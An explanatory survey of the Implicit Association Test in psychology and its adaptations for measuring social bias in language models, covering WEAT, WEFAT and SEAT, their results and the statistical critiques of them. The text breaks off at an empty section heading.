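# Implicit association tests for language models, from word embeddings to chat models

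## The Implicit Association Test in people, and how well it predicts behaviour

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed sorting task that psychologists use to estimate how strongly a person links two categories, such as a social group and an attribute, without asking about the link. The person sorts words or pictures with two keys, and each key is shared by a pair of categories. The experimenter infers the strength of an association from how much faster the person sorts with one pairing than with the reverse. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the test in 1998. It became one of the most widely used instruments in social psychology. It also became one of the most disputed, largely because a person's IAT score only weakly predicts their behaviour.

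Since 2016, computer scientists have adapted the IAT for language models, first by comparing the vectors that represent words in a model and later by asking chat models to pair words. These adaptations use the IAT's design and vocabulary, and much of the argument about what IAT scores mean also applies to them.

### The procedure, block by block

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, began with a contrast on which nearly everybody agrees: people like flowers better than insects. Their 32 students saw one word at a time and pressed a left or a right key. Some words named flowers (rose, tulip) or insects (bee, wasp); others had a pleasant meaning (happy, peace) or an unpleasant one (rotten, ugly). The original version had five steps. The layout that became standard has seven blocks, as Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding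 and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe it. With flowers and insects it runs like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | flowers | insects |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant words | unpleasant words |
| 3 (practice) | 20 | flowers and pleasant words | insects and unpleasant words |
| 4 (test) | 40 | flowers and pleasant words | insects and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | insects | flowers |
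| 6 (practice) | 20 | insects and pleasant words | flowers and unpleasant words |
| 7 (test) | 40 | insects and pleasant words | flowers and unpleasant words |

In blocks 1 and 2, people learn the two sorting rules separately. Blocks 3 and 4 combine the rules, alternating flower or insect names with pleasant or unpleasant words, and categories that most people feel belong together share a key. Block 5 reverses the rule for flowers and insects, and blocks 6 and 7 combine the rules again, so that pleasant words now share a key with insects. This changes which categories share a key, but each word is as easy to classify as before.

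In the 1998 experiment, the students took about 167 milliseconds longer per word when pleasant words shared a key with insects than when they shared one with flowers. The standardised effect was d = 1.35, meaning that the average difference (computed on the logarithms of the times) was 1.35 times its spread across people. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. In this comparison and a parallel one between musical instruments and weapons, the students handled the easy pairing about as fast as they sorted a single pair of categories, so the effect came from their slowing down on the harder pairing.

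The order of the pairings also affects the size of the effect. Across the two contrasts, it averaged 223 milliseconds when the easy pairing came first and 129 when it came second, probably because practising one assignment of keys interferes with learning the opposite one. Experimenters therefore give half the participants the pairings in reverse order.

The test compares one pairing with its reverse, so its result is always relative. People who respond faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words may like flowers, dislike insects, or both.

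### From reaction times to a D-score

A raw difference in milliseconds has a flaw: people who respond slowly to everything tend to show larger differences. To find a better score, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji compared many scoring rules on data from a demonstration website at Yale, where visitors completed about 1.2 million tests between October 1998 and May 2002. They recommended the measure now known as the D-score, which a researcher computes as follows:

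1. Delete every trial slower than 10,000 milliseconds, and drop any participant who answered more than 10% of trials in under 300 milliseconds.
2. Replace the time of each wrong answer with the average time of the correct answers in that block plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds.
3. Subtract the average time in block 3 from that in block 6, and the average in block 4 from that in block 7.
4. Divide each difference by the standard deviation of the participant's own times in the two blocks concerned.
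5. Average the two quotients.

For example, a hypothetical participant averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 with no errors. In block 6 she sorts 19 of the 20 words correctly, at an average of 950 milliseconds. Her one error counts as 950 + 600 = 1,550 milliseconds, so the block average becomes (19 × 950 + 1,550) / 20 = 980. The difference between these two practice blocks is 180 milliseconds. If her times in them have a standard deviation of 300, the first quotient is 180 / 300 = 0.60. In the longer blocks 4 and 7 she averages 720 and 888 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 240, so the second quotient is 168 / 240 = 0.70. Her D-score is the average of the two quotients, 0.65. The score is positive because she sorted faster when flowers were paired with pleasant words.

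Dividing by the person's own variability corrects for slow responding. If one person shows the same pattern as another but takes twice as long over every word, both the difference in milliseconds and the standard deviation double, so D stays nearly the same. In the Yale data, scores from the older scoring rules correlated between .16 and .30 with a person's average speed, while the correlation for the D-score with the 600-millisecond penalty was practically zero.

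Other artefacts remain under the new formula. People who had taken an IAT before still scored somewhat lower than newcomers, and the order of the pairings still affected scores on tests without extra practice in the reversed blocks. Researchers also disagree about what causes the slowdown. It may come from associations, from the effort of switching between two sorting rules, or from a habit of grouping together whatever stands out, such as negative words and unfamiliar names.

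### Why psychologists wanted an indirect measure

A questionnaire that asks people what they think of a group is a direct, or explicit, measure, because respondents can see what the researcher is judging. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, can distort the results. People may also not know their own associations well enough to report them. With an indirect measure, the researcher gives respondents a different task and infers their attitude from how they perform it.

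Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz hoped that having people sort words quickly would overcome both obstacles. In their second experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students each found it easier to pair pleasant words with surnames from their own ethnic group. In the third, White students who described themselves as unprejudiced still sorted faster when pleasant words shared a key with typically White first names than with typically Black ones.

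The word "implicit" has two meanings in this research. The first is psychological. In 1995, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people fail to identify, or identify wrongly, by introspection, and that influence their feelings and actions. The second meaning is methodological and describes only the type of measure. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) deliberately keep to this meaning in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* and leave the underlying mental systems open. They had some reason for caution, because their own results suggested that people may have more conscious access to what the IAT measures than the 1995 definition allows. Only the methodological meaning applies to a language model without further argument.

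IAT scores agree modestly with questionnaire answers. In the flower and insect experiment and its companion on instruments and weapons, the average correlation was .19, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The Yale data give more precise estimates because each test drew thousands of respondents. The D-score's correlation with self-report was about .17 for attitudes to age, .25 for the stereotype that links men with science and women with the arts, .36 for race, and .78 for preference between George W. Bush and Al Gore in the 2000 election.

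A gap between direct and indirect scores is weak evidence of concealment unless something else, such as behaviour, supports it. Concealment could explain the low figures, and the election result fits, since few people are ashamed of their candidate. But a correlation can also be low because people barely differ in the first place, as the 1998 paper notes about liking flowers, and measurement error lowers correlations further. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji even treated a *higher* correlation with self-report as a sign of a better scoring rule, because they assumed that association strength contributes to both measures. They compared this to height and weight, which are different things but should correlate more strongly when height is measured with a more precise ruler.

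### How well the score predicts behaviour

To find out whether the IAT predicts behaviour, researchers give people the test and record something they do, such as how far they sit from a Black stranger or which applicants they would hire. Meta-analyses pool the correlations between IAT scores and behaviour from many such studies, and their estimates have fallen over time.

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test: III*, pooled 122 research reports with 14,900 participants and found an average correlation of .274 between IAT scores and measures of behaviour, judgement or physiological response. Self-reports correlated more strongly on average, at .361, but their results varied far more and were weaker on socially sensitive topics. On this account, the IAT had the advantage where people guard their answers. However, the pooled studies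 covered a very broad range of topics, including drug use and consumer preferences as well as race.

*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity, with 5,433 participants in total. The average correlation was .148, according to Replication Index, a blog on the replicability of psychological research. This was lower than the figure in the 2009 analysis, which had claimed a special advantage for the test on this topic.

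Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) reanalysed the evidence and answered that even small effects can matter a great deal to society if they affect many people, or the same person repeatedly. Oswald's group replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that every meta-analysis so far indicated that IAT scores are poor predictors of ethnic and racial discrimination, and that the societal significance of the small effects is unknown.

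The largest of these analyses, by Kurdi and colleagues, covers behaviour towards social groups of all kinds and includes 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. The average correlation for the standard IAT was .10. Greenwald and Banaji co-wrote the analysis, so hostile selection of studies cannot explain the low figure. If anything, the group chose rules that would lower it, keeping studies with far-fetched pairings, such as one that related racial attitudes to tobacco use.

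If people are split into halves by IAT score, and again by how biased their behaviour is, a correlation of .10 between the two splits means that 55 of every 100 high scorers fall in the more biased half, compared with 45 of every 100 low scorers. Even a correlation of .274, for which the figures would be about 64 and 36, is too weak to justify judging an individual by their IAT score.

Kurdi and colleagues consider any single average misleading because results differ so much between studies. They estimate that the true correlation in a comparable study could plausibly lie anywhere from -.14 to .32. When they used IAT scores and self-reports together to predict behaviour, each made a small independent contribution of about the same size. Prediction also depended heavily on study design. It was better when the behaviour, like the IAT, compared two groups (for example, donations to one student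 group versus another) than when it involved a single group. The average correlation was .37 in thirteen studies with all the favourable design features and .02 in six studies with few of them.

The .37 correlation calls for some caution because it rests on a handful of studies. One of the favourable features is an abstract that presents the link between IAT and behaviour as the main topic, and according to the meta-analysis, some researchers may have given the link that prominence only after finding it. The underlying studies were also weak, since half of them had 40 participants or fewer, and a sample of 40 can reliably detect only correlations above about .43.

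The argument that small effects add up assumes that whatever the IAT measures causes discrimination, which a correlation cannot establish, according to Replication Index. Experiments that try to change IAT scores test this more directly. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with about 87,000 participants. Many procedures changed scores on the IAT and similar tests, usually by a little, but behaviour hardly changed, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour that did occur. Most of the procedures were brief, single sessions, so a lasting change in associations might have a larger effect. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that an IAT score directly measures what drives discrimination.

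### A hidden attitude, or a trace of the environment

The test predicts individual behaviour weakly, but its results for groups are very regular. In the Yale data, the average preference for young over old was 1.38 standard deviations from zero, and the average preference for White over Black was about 1.0. This raises the question of what kind of thing can be so marked in a population yet uninformative about its members.

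The usual interpretation is that the score reflects a personal attitude that the test-taker hides or does not notice. The Yale website encouraged this interpretation by describing each visitor's association as "strong", "medium" or "slight", although its help pages also explained that many people with an automatic preference for White faces are not prejudiced in the ordinary sense. If the score reflects a personal attitude, weak prediction of behaviour is a technical problem that larger samples and better-matched behaviours should reduce.

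Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) argue in *The Bias of Crowds* that a person's score comes largely from their surroundings. Associations come to mind because the environment makes them available, through such things as who holds which jobs in a town, who appears in crime reports and which words occur together. One person's score varies from week to week with circumstances and noise, but these fluctuations cancel out when scores are averaged over a city or a country. The average therefore reflects, fairly stably, the environment those people share. This would explain why average bias can persist while individual scores change on retesting, and why regional averages can track regional inequalities.

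Stable averages do not settle whether the IAT measures a personal trait or the environment, however, because averaging thousands of poor measurements of a real personal trait would also give a steady result. Links between IAT scores and features of a place are better evidence for the environmental reading, but they can be hard to interpret. Kurdi and colleagues cite research that found more race bias in more racially diverse regions, which they had to count as a negative result for the IAT as a predictor. The two readings are also not entirely exclusive, since a person can absorb a regularity from their surroundings and come to hold it as an attitude.

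If IAT results largely reflect regularities in the environment, even a system with no attitudes should reproduce them after learning from a large enough record of that environment. Written text is such a record, and the first adaptation of the IAT for computers, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), was used to look for the same associations in it.

### Terms for the models

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns the vector from the words that appear near that word in text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vector for "flower" may be closer to the one for "pleasant" than the vector for "insect" is, and a researcher can measure this difference without timing anyone's responses.

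A sentence encoder produces a vector for a whole sentence. It takes the surrounding words into account, so it represents "bank" differently in "river bank" and "savings bank", whereas a classic word embedding gives the word the same vector everywhere.

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. People use it by writing prompts, and researchers can test it through its written answers, even without access to its internal vectors.

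Alignment training is further training, often on human judgements of which of two answers is better, that teaches a chat model to be polite and to refuse some requests. It can also teach a model to reject a stereotype when a user asks about it directly. Direct questions may therefore miss a model's biases, much as questionnaires can miss the biases of people who give socially desirable answers.

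## 2016 to 2018: the test is moved to word embeddings

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used the word lists from published IATs to look for the same associations in a word embedding. They circulated a draft in August 2016, and *Science* published the paper the following April. Their test, WEAT, replaces the IAT's reaction times with the angles between word vectors. Faster sorting in the IAT corresponds to a relative difference in these angles. For example, flower names lean more towards pleasant words over unpleasant ones than insect names do, even if all the angles are wide.

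The three researchers wanted results that would hold for software in actual use, so they downloaded vectors that the developers of GloVe, a widely used embedding method, had already trained on 840 billion words of web text. GloVe counts how often words occur together in a ten-word window, then adjusts the vectors to reproduce the logarithms of those counts as closely as possible. Each word gets only 300 numbers, far too few to store its counts with 2.2 million other words. Because of this compression, two words can get similar vectors even if they rarely appear side by side.

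### Computing a WEAT score

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product (multiply the first numbers, the second numbers and so on, and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite vectors. WEAT applies it to four lists of words. X and Y are the target words, such as flowers and insects, and A and B are the attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The calculation has four parts:

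1. The association of a single word w is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B. The paper writes this as s(w, A, B).
2. The test statistic is the sum of these associations over X minus their sum over Y.
3. The permutation test pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a statistic at least as large as the real one.
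4. The effect size d is the average association in X minus the average association in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words.

In a toy example with two-dimensional vectors, "pleasant" is (1, 0), "unpleasant" is (0, 1), and each target list has two words.

| Word | Vector | Length | Cosine with "pleasant" | Cosine with "unpleasant" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
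| rose | (24, 7) | 25 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| tulip | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| bee | (8, 6) | 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| wasp | (7, 24) | 25 | 0.28 | 0.96 | -0.68 |

The vector for "bee" is twice as long as the one for "tulip" but points the same way, so the two words have the same association. The associations add up to 0.88 for the flowers and -0.48 for the insects, which makes the test statistic 1.36. The averages are 0.44 and -0.24, a difference of 0.68. The four associations have a standard deviation of 0.491, so d = 0.68 / 0.491 = 1.38.

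An effect size of 1.36 is large by the usual convention for human studies, but four words are very weak evidence. There are six ways to split them into two pairs. Only the real split and the one that swaps "tulip" and "bee" reach 1.36, so the p-value is 2/6, or .33.

The effect size cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 when all the words in X share one association and all the words in Y share a lower one. Every word is then half the gap away from the overall average, so the standard deviation is half the gap. The size of the gap makes no difference. If all four associations in the table were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.38. A large effect size means the two lists separate cleanly, which they can do even if the associations are tiny.

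### The human results and the embedding results

Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs about attitudes found across society for which they could get lists of words instead of pictures. The GloVe vectors reproduced the direction of the human result in all eight tests. The researchers then repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Word2vec learns by predicting which words occur near each other. The table gives the effect sizes from the *Science* version and its supplement.

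| Target words | Attribute words | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| maths / arts | male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
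| science / arts | male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | -0.08 |

The gender results do not depend on which embedding is used, but in two of the tests that use names, the race effect is less than half as large in word2vec and the age effect disappears. The 2016 draft by Caliskan and colleagues reported significant effects in every test with word2vec, but the supplement to the published paper lists the age test as an exception. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker replication to the smaller corpus, in which many names are rare. Even in the GloVe data, 18 of the original 50 African American names were too rare to use, so the researchers deleted 18 European American names at random to keep the lists equal.

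The two columns can be compared for direction but for very little else. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes across a row, for example to conclude that web text is more biased than people about careers and less biased about science. In the IAT, d is a difference divided by its spread across people. An embedding has no test subjects, so WEAT divides by the spread across words. The vectors also pool everyone who wrote the web pages, a group that represents no particular population, and they don't show how much those writers differ from one another. The closest human equivalent is an IAT average for a whole population, and Caliskan and colleagues call even that a loose analogy.

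The statistical significance of a given d also depends on the number of words. With eight target words a side, randomly shuffling the labels produces effect sizes that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The GloVe figure of 1.06 for maths and arts is therefore only about two standard deviations from chance, consistent with the paper's p-value of .018. With 25 words a side, as in the flower test, the standard deviation is below 0.3, so that test's effect size of 1.50 is much further from chance. The convention that 0.8 is a large effect comes from studies of people and does not apply to word embeddings.

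*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) goes further and argues that the test "manufactures false confidence" by averaging too early. Each word's association is an average over many attribute words, but the permutation test ignores the variation behind that average. Large effect sizes were not unusual even in the paper's simulations where similarities for two groups of words came from the same distribution, so that no real difference existed. The permutation test guards against a lucky choice of target words but not of attribute words, because it keeps the attribute words fixed.

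### The names from the résumé study

Economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan later argued that implicit bias helps explain the gap.

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on the names from that study, keeping 16 of the 18 in each group for GloVe. With the pleasant and unpleasant words of the original IAT, the GloVe effect size was 1.50 in favour of the European American names. With a shorter list of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words from a later study, it was 1.28. In word2vec, which had vectors for all 18 names in each group, the figures were 1.24 and 0.72. Changing the word list changed the size of the effect, especially in word2vec, but not its direction.

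They present this as additional evidence that implicit bias contributed to the employers' choices, but it is rather indirect. WEAT compared the two sets of names as wholes and did not check whether the names with the worst associations also drew the fewest interviews. It also did not test any employers. An employer who openly preferred White applicants would have produced the same gap in interviews, and the names would have had the same vectors. The result does establish that a program that scores text with these vectors is biased toward one set of names from the start. For example, the draft describes a crude tool that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is. It would score a review higher for mentioning an actor with a European American name than for mentioning one with an African American name.

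### WEFAT: comparing vectors with statistics

Some associations in text are accurate. Most nurses are women, and a vector for "nurse" that leans towards female words might simply record that fact. To examine this, Caliskan and colleagues devised a second test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It uses one list of target words and a real-world number for each of them, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. The score for a word w is

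s(w, A, B) = (average cosine with A − average cosine with B) / (standard deviation of the cosines of w with all the words in A and B)

Here the division is done separately for each word, so every occupation gets its own standardised score. The researchers then use linear regression to check whether the scores predict the real-world numbers.

They used 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for occupations. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations with no suitable single word. Across the remaining 50 occupations, the correlation between how strongly the vector was associated with women and the share of women in the job was .90. They also compared the vectors of 50 first names that both men and women have with data from the 1990 census. Many such names are also ordinary words ("Will"), so they removed the fifth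 of the candidates whose vectors were least like those of names. The correlation was .84, and they suspect that the age of the census data lowered it.

These correlations complicate the word "bias", because the same vector contains both a fact about the labour market and a stereotype that could harm a job applicant, and nothing in the embedding separates them. In the draft, the researchers were sceptical of "debiasing" embeddings because deleting the association would also delete the information. They suggested controlling what a system does with an association instead, and gave Google Translate as an example of a system that failed to do this. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time rendered the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "He is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". For the 50 occupations, the vector's gender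 association almost perfectly predicted which pronoun the translation used.

A correlation of .90 does not show whether the vectors exaggerate the gender imbalance in each occupation. The correlation would be just as high if every occupation's vector leaned twice as far towards one gender as its workforce did. Later work on how embeddings treat word counts suggests some exaggeration.

### Word choice and word frequency

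Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT can find an association where the text contains none, both in GloVe and in the standard form of word2vec. In these embeddings the dot product of two vectors reflects how often the two words occur together, so a word is neutral between two attribute words if its dot products with them are equal. But WEAT uses cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of each attribute vector, and that length depends on how common the attribute word is.

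Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 5 and a dot product of 6 with both "pleasant" and "unpleasant", whose vectors have lengths 2 and 3. The cosines are 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6 and 6 / (5 × 3) = 0.4. WEAT then gives the word an association of 0.2 with pleasantness, entirely because "pleasant" and "unpleasant" differ in frequency. The problem is usually small for gender, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most texts. But the tests on race and age use lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which may not be equally common.

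Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that with one target word on each side, the effect size is always 2 or -2. They could therefore get almost any result they liked by choosing the attribute words. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they used "woman" and "man". When they compared "dog" with "cat", a test statistic of 0.001 still gave the maximum effect size.

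No result in the *Science* paper comes from lists that short. Caliskan and colleagues used six to 32 target words per side because single words have several meanings and give noisy results. They took the lists from earlier psychological studies, which left them little room to pick convenient words. The door and curtain example is therefore better evidence against careless later uses of WEAT than against the original findings. The frequency argument is harder to answer because longer lists do not remove the problem. But Ethayarajh and colleagues did not rerun the published tests with frequencies balanced, so their proof does not show how much of the race effect is due to frequency.

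WEAT scores also depend on how common the target words are. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) compared WEAT scores for names in text from different parts of the United States with measures of prejudice in the same places. The scores predicted prejudice, but only through the frequency of the names. Where text mentioned typically Black names less often, their vectors were more negative. How rarely a community writes about some of its members may well be a sign of prejudice, but it is different from what people write about them.

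Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement for WEAT. RIPA takes the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", or the main direction shared by several such pairs, scales it to length 1 and computes its dot product with a word's vector. Because RIPA does not divide by the lengths of the two attribute vectors separately, a difference in frequency between the two attribute words no longer skews the score. RIPA also lets researchers compare the association in the embedding with the one that word counts alone would predict.

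In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, 200 neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text itself. For 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of the gender association rose from 0.25 in the text to 0.45 in the embedding. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.19 to 1.05. The cause is probably the compression that makes embeddings useful, which draws "nurse" towards all the words that appear in similar contexts to female words, as well as towards the female words it occurs with. An embedding therefore distorts its text most for the words that a test of stereotypes uses.

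Scores also depend on chance during training and on a small number of documents. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) trained GloVe repeatedly on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The effect size for science and arts averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs that differed only in their random starting point. On a small corpus of simplified Wikipedia articles, the effect size for instruments and weapons, one of the strongest contrasts in people, was only 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

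They then estimated how much each article contributed to the score. Obituaries of male scientists raised it, and an article about the barriers facing women in astronomy lowered it. The effect in the *New York Times* reversed when they removed the 0.07% of articles that raised the score most. This is partly because the test includes rare words such as "hers" and "astronomy", and a few articles can change the vectors of rare words a lot.

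The reversal required a search for the most influential articles. When Brunet and colleagues removed articles at random, the scores changed significantly in only two of 36 trials, both on the small Wikipedia corpus. A WEAT result from a large corpus is therefore fairly robust to the random removal of articles but easy to manipulate by choosing which articles to remove.

A WEAT score of zero has to be interpreted as carefully as a high one, because the test is relative, like the IAT, and two strong associations can cancel out. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) gives the example of an embedding in which "secretary" and "engineer" are equally associated with "he". The score is zero, although both words have a gender association.

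Caliskan and colleagues built the test to show that text contains the associations the IAT finds in people, and most of these weaknesses do limited damage to that claim. They matter more for how others used the test. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), WEAT began as an indicator of bias, and researchers later repurposed it as a predictor.

### Openly stated and unstated bias in text

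The IAT is of interest because the attitudes people state can differ from those suggested by how they sort words and images. Embeddings are learned from text, which consists of what people say, so it is not obvious why they should match the IAT rather than a questionnaire. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) raise this objection in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, and it carries some weight because Greenwald co-invented the IAT. They argue that a WEAT score reflects explicit and implicit bias together and measures neither properly.

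The researchers sorted sentences from Wikipedia and social media, in English and Chinese, into explicit and implicit ones. A sentence counted as explicit if it named a group or category together with an evaluative word ("Flower is not beautiful"), and as implicit if it named only a member of the category ("Rose is beautiful"). A program then rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers compared the averages. In both English collections, the explicit sentences were more positive about African Americans than European Americans, while the implicit ones, which mention typical first names, were more positive about European Americans. In the Chinese collections, the two measures instead disagreed on whether China or America was favoured. The gap between the measures on such social topics was wider in Wikipedia than on social media, as one would expect if writers guard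 their opinions more in an encyclopaedia.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair WEAT by deleting the explicit sentences from each collection and running the test on the rest. In most cases the result differed significantly from the full-text result, and the difference was larger for the social topics than for insects or weapons. So openly stated opinions do affect WEAT scores. However, the repaired scores did not always agree with the sentence ratings that were supposed to measure the same implicit bias, and the researchers could only guess why.

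Their dividing line is also debatable. "Rose is beautiful" is an open statement about roses and is implicit only about flowers in general. The method works better for first names, because a writer who describes one man called Jamal as rude has not stated an opinion about Black people, and a pattern appears only over thousands of such sentences. This is close to the methodological sense of "implicit".

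Bhatia and Walasek (2023) offer some evidence that word embeddings capture more than openly held opinions. Their model, which also uses word vectors, predicted people's implicit attitudes better than the explicit attitudes the same people reported on a questionnaire did. If text contained mainly openly held opinions, we would expect the questionnaire to predict implicit attitudes at least as well as the model.

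Even a close match would not show that people learn their associations from language, as Caliskan and colleagues suggest they might. Hauser and Schwarz (2022) point out that people's conscious beliefs may shape both how they write and how they perform on an IAT. Their study therefore used words that hardly anyone has an opinion about. People rate the verb "cause" as neutral, for example, but in actual text it mostly appears next to bad things. An association with such a word cannot easily come from a conscious belief, so these words test what language alone can teach more cleanly than the names of social groups do.

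## 2019 to 2022: sentence encoders, and the weak link between embedding scores and behaviour

WEAT needs one fixed vector for each word. GloVe and word2vec provide that, but the language models that began to replace them in 2018, including ELMo, BERT and GPT, read a whole sentence and compute a new vector for each word in it. To compare "nurse" with "woman", a researcher must choose a sentence for each word, and the choice affects the score.

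Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, calculated that with five words in each of WEAT's four lists and two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways to pick one vector for each word, and each may give a different effect size. They also showed that a single sentence can mislead. BERT, which learns by filling in blanks, completed "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but it completed both "The man is known for his" and "The woman is known for her" with "wit".

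### SEAT: bland sentences around the same words

May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. They put the words from the WEAT lists into short template sentences, such as "This is Katie", "Katie is here" and "That is happy". They call these templates "semantically bleached" because they add as little meaning as possible to the word. An encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and the WEAT formulas apply to these vectors unchanged.

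They tested seven encoders. The simplest, CBoW, averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence, so it still ignores context. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) produce a single vector for each sentence. ELMo, GPT and BERT produce one vector per word, so the researchers had to reduce these to one per sentence. They averaged the vectors for ELMo, took the last one for GPT, and used the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence for BERT.

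May and colleagues also added two stereotypes that are hard to test with single words. One portrays Black women as loud and angry, and they tested it by comparing first names typical of Black and White women. The other is the "double bind" that psychologists have described for women at work. When a woman clearly succeeds in a typically male job, people tend to like her less than an equally successful man, and when her success is uncertain, they tend to see her as less competent than a man in the same position. The table gives effect sizes for the bland sentences. An asterisk marks results significant at the .01 level after correction for the large number of tests.

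| Test | CBoW | InferSent | GenSen | USE | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.56* | 1.65* | 1.22* | 1.38* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European / African American names, pleasantness | 0.52* | 1.07* | 0.97* | 0.32 | -0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| male / female names, career and family | 1.74* | 1.69* | 1.63* | 0.83* | -0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| angry Black woman stereotype | 0.62* | 0.98* | 1.05* | -0.19 | 0.52 | -0.07 | -0.17 |
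| male / female names, competence | 0.79* | 0.57 | 0.83* | 0.25 | -0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

All seven encoders reproduced the harmless association between flowers and pleasantness. The older ones also reproduced most of the social stereotypes, while ELMo, GPT and BERT reproduced none of those in the table at this level of significance. Some encoders associated women's names with incompetence in the bland sentences, but these do not mention a job, so the results are not evidence of a double bind. With sentences that did describe the situation, such as "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills", no result survived the correction, so the test did not show that a woman's success at work made any difference.

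The asterisks somewhat overstate the evidence. Each name appears in eight templates, which gives the permutation test eight times as many items to shuffle. This is why ELMo's small effect for flowers is significant, while the effect of 1.81 for careers in CBoW's single-word version does not survive the correction. The test treats "This is Adam" and "That is Adam" as separate evidence, although they are nearly the same sentence. A low p-value in SEAT is therefore a poor guide to whether the result would hold for other names.

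May and colleagues advise against concluding from the table that newer models were less biased, because the developers had trained these models on ordinary text without any particular measures against bias. They write that SEAT, like WEAT, "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence".

Their results also contained patterns that made little sense. The test that links maths with men and arts with women should give similar results to the one for science and arts, since both contrast the same kinds of subject and use lists of the same length. In CBoW, the p-value was .00001 for both tests. In BERT, it was .00001 for maths and .14 for science, and in GPT, it was .89 for maths and .0001 for science.

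The three tests on race gave even stranger results for ELMo. Their word lists get shorter from one test to the next, which should weaken the evidence and raise the p-values, but ELMo's p-values fell from 1 to .97 to .0001. The permutation test is one-sided, so a p-value of 1 means that practically every random shuffle of the names gave a more stereotyped result than the real grouping. ELMo's associations therefore clearly contradicted the stereotype with one set of lists and clearly matched it with another, although all the lists are supposed to represent the same two groups and the same contrast between pleasant and unpleasant.

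May and colleagues conclude that the words in a list do not form a coherent concept for these encoders. They suspect that the templates are less neutral than they look, or that cosine similarity is a poor way to compare the vectors of newer models. Either problem also weakens the positive results. A significant score shows an association for the tested words in these sentences, but other words for the same group might not share it.

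### Encoding the word or the whole sentence

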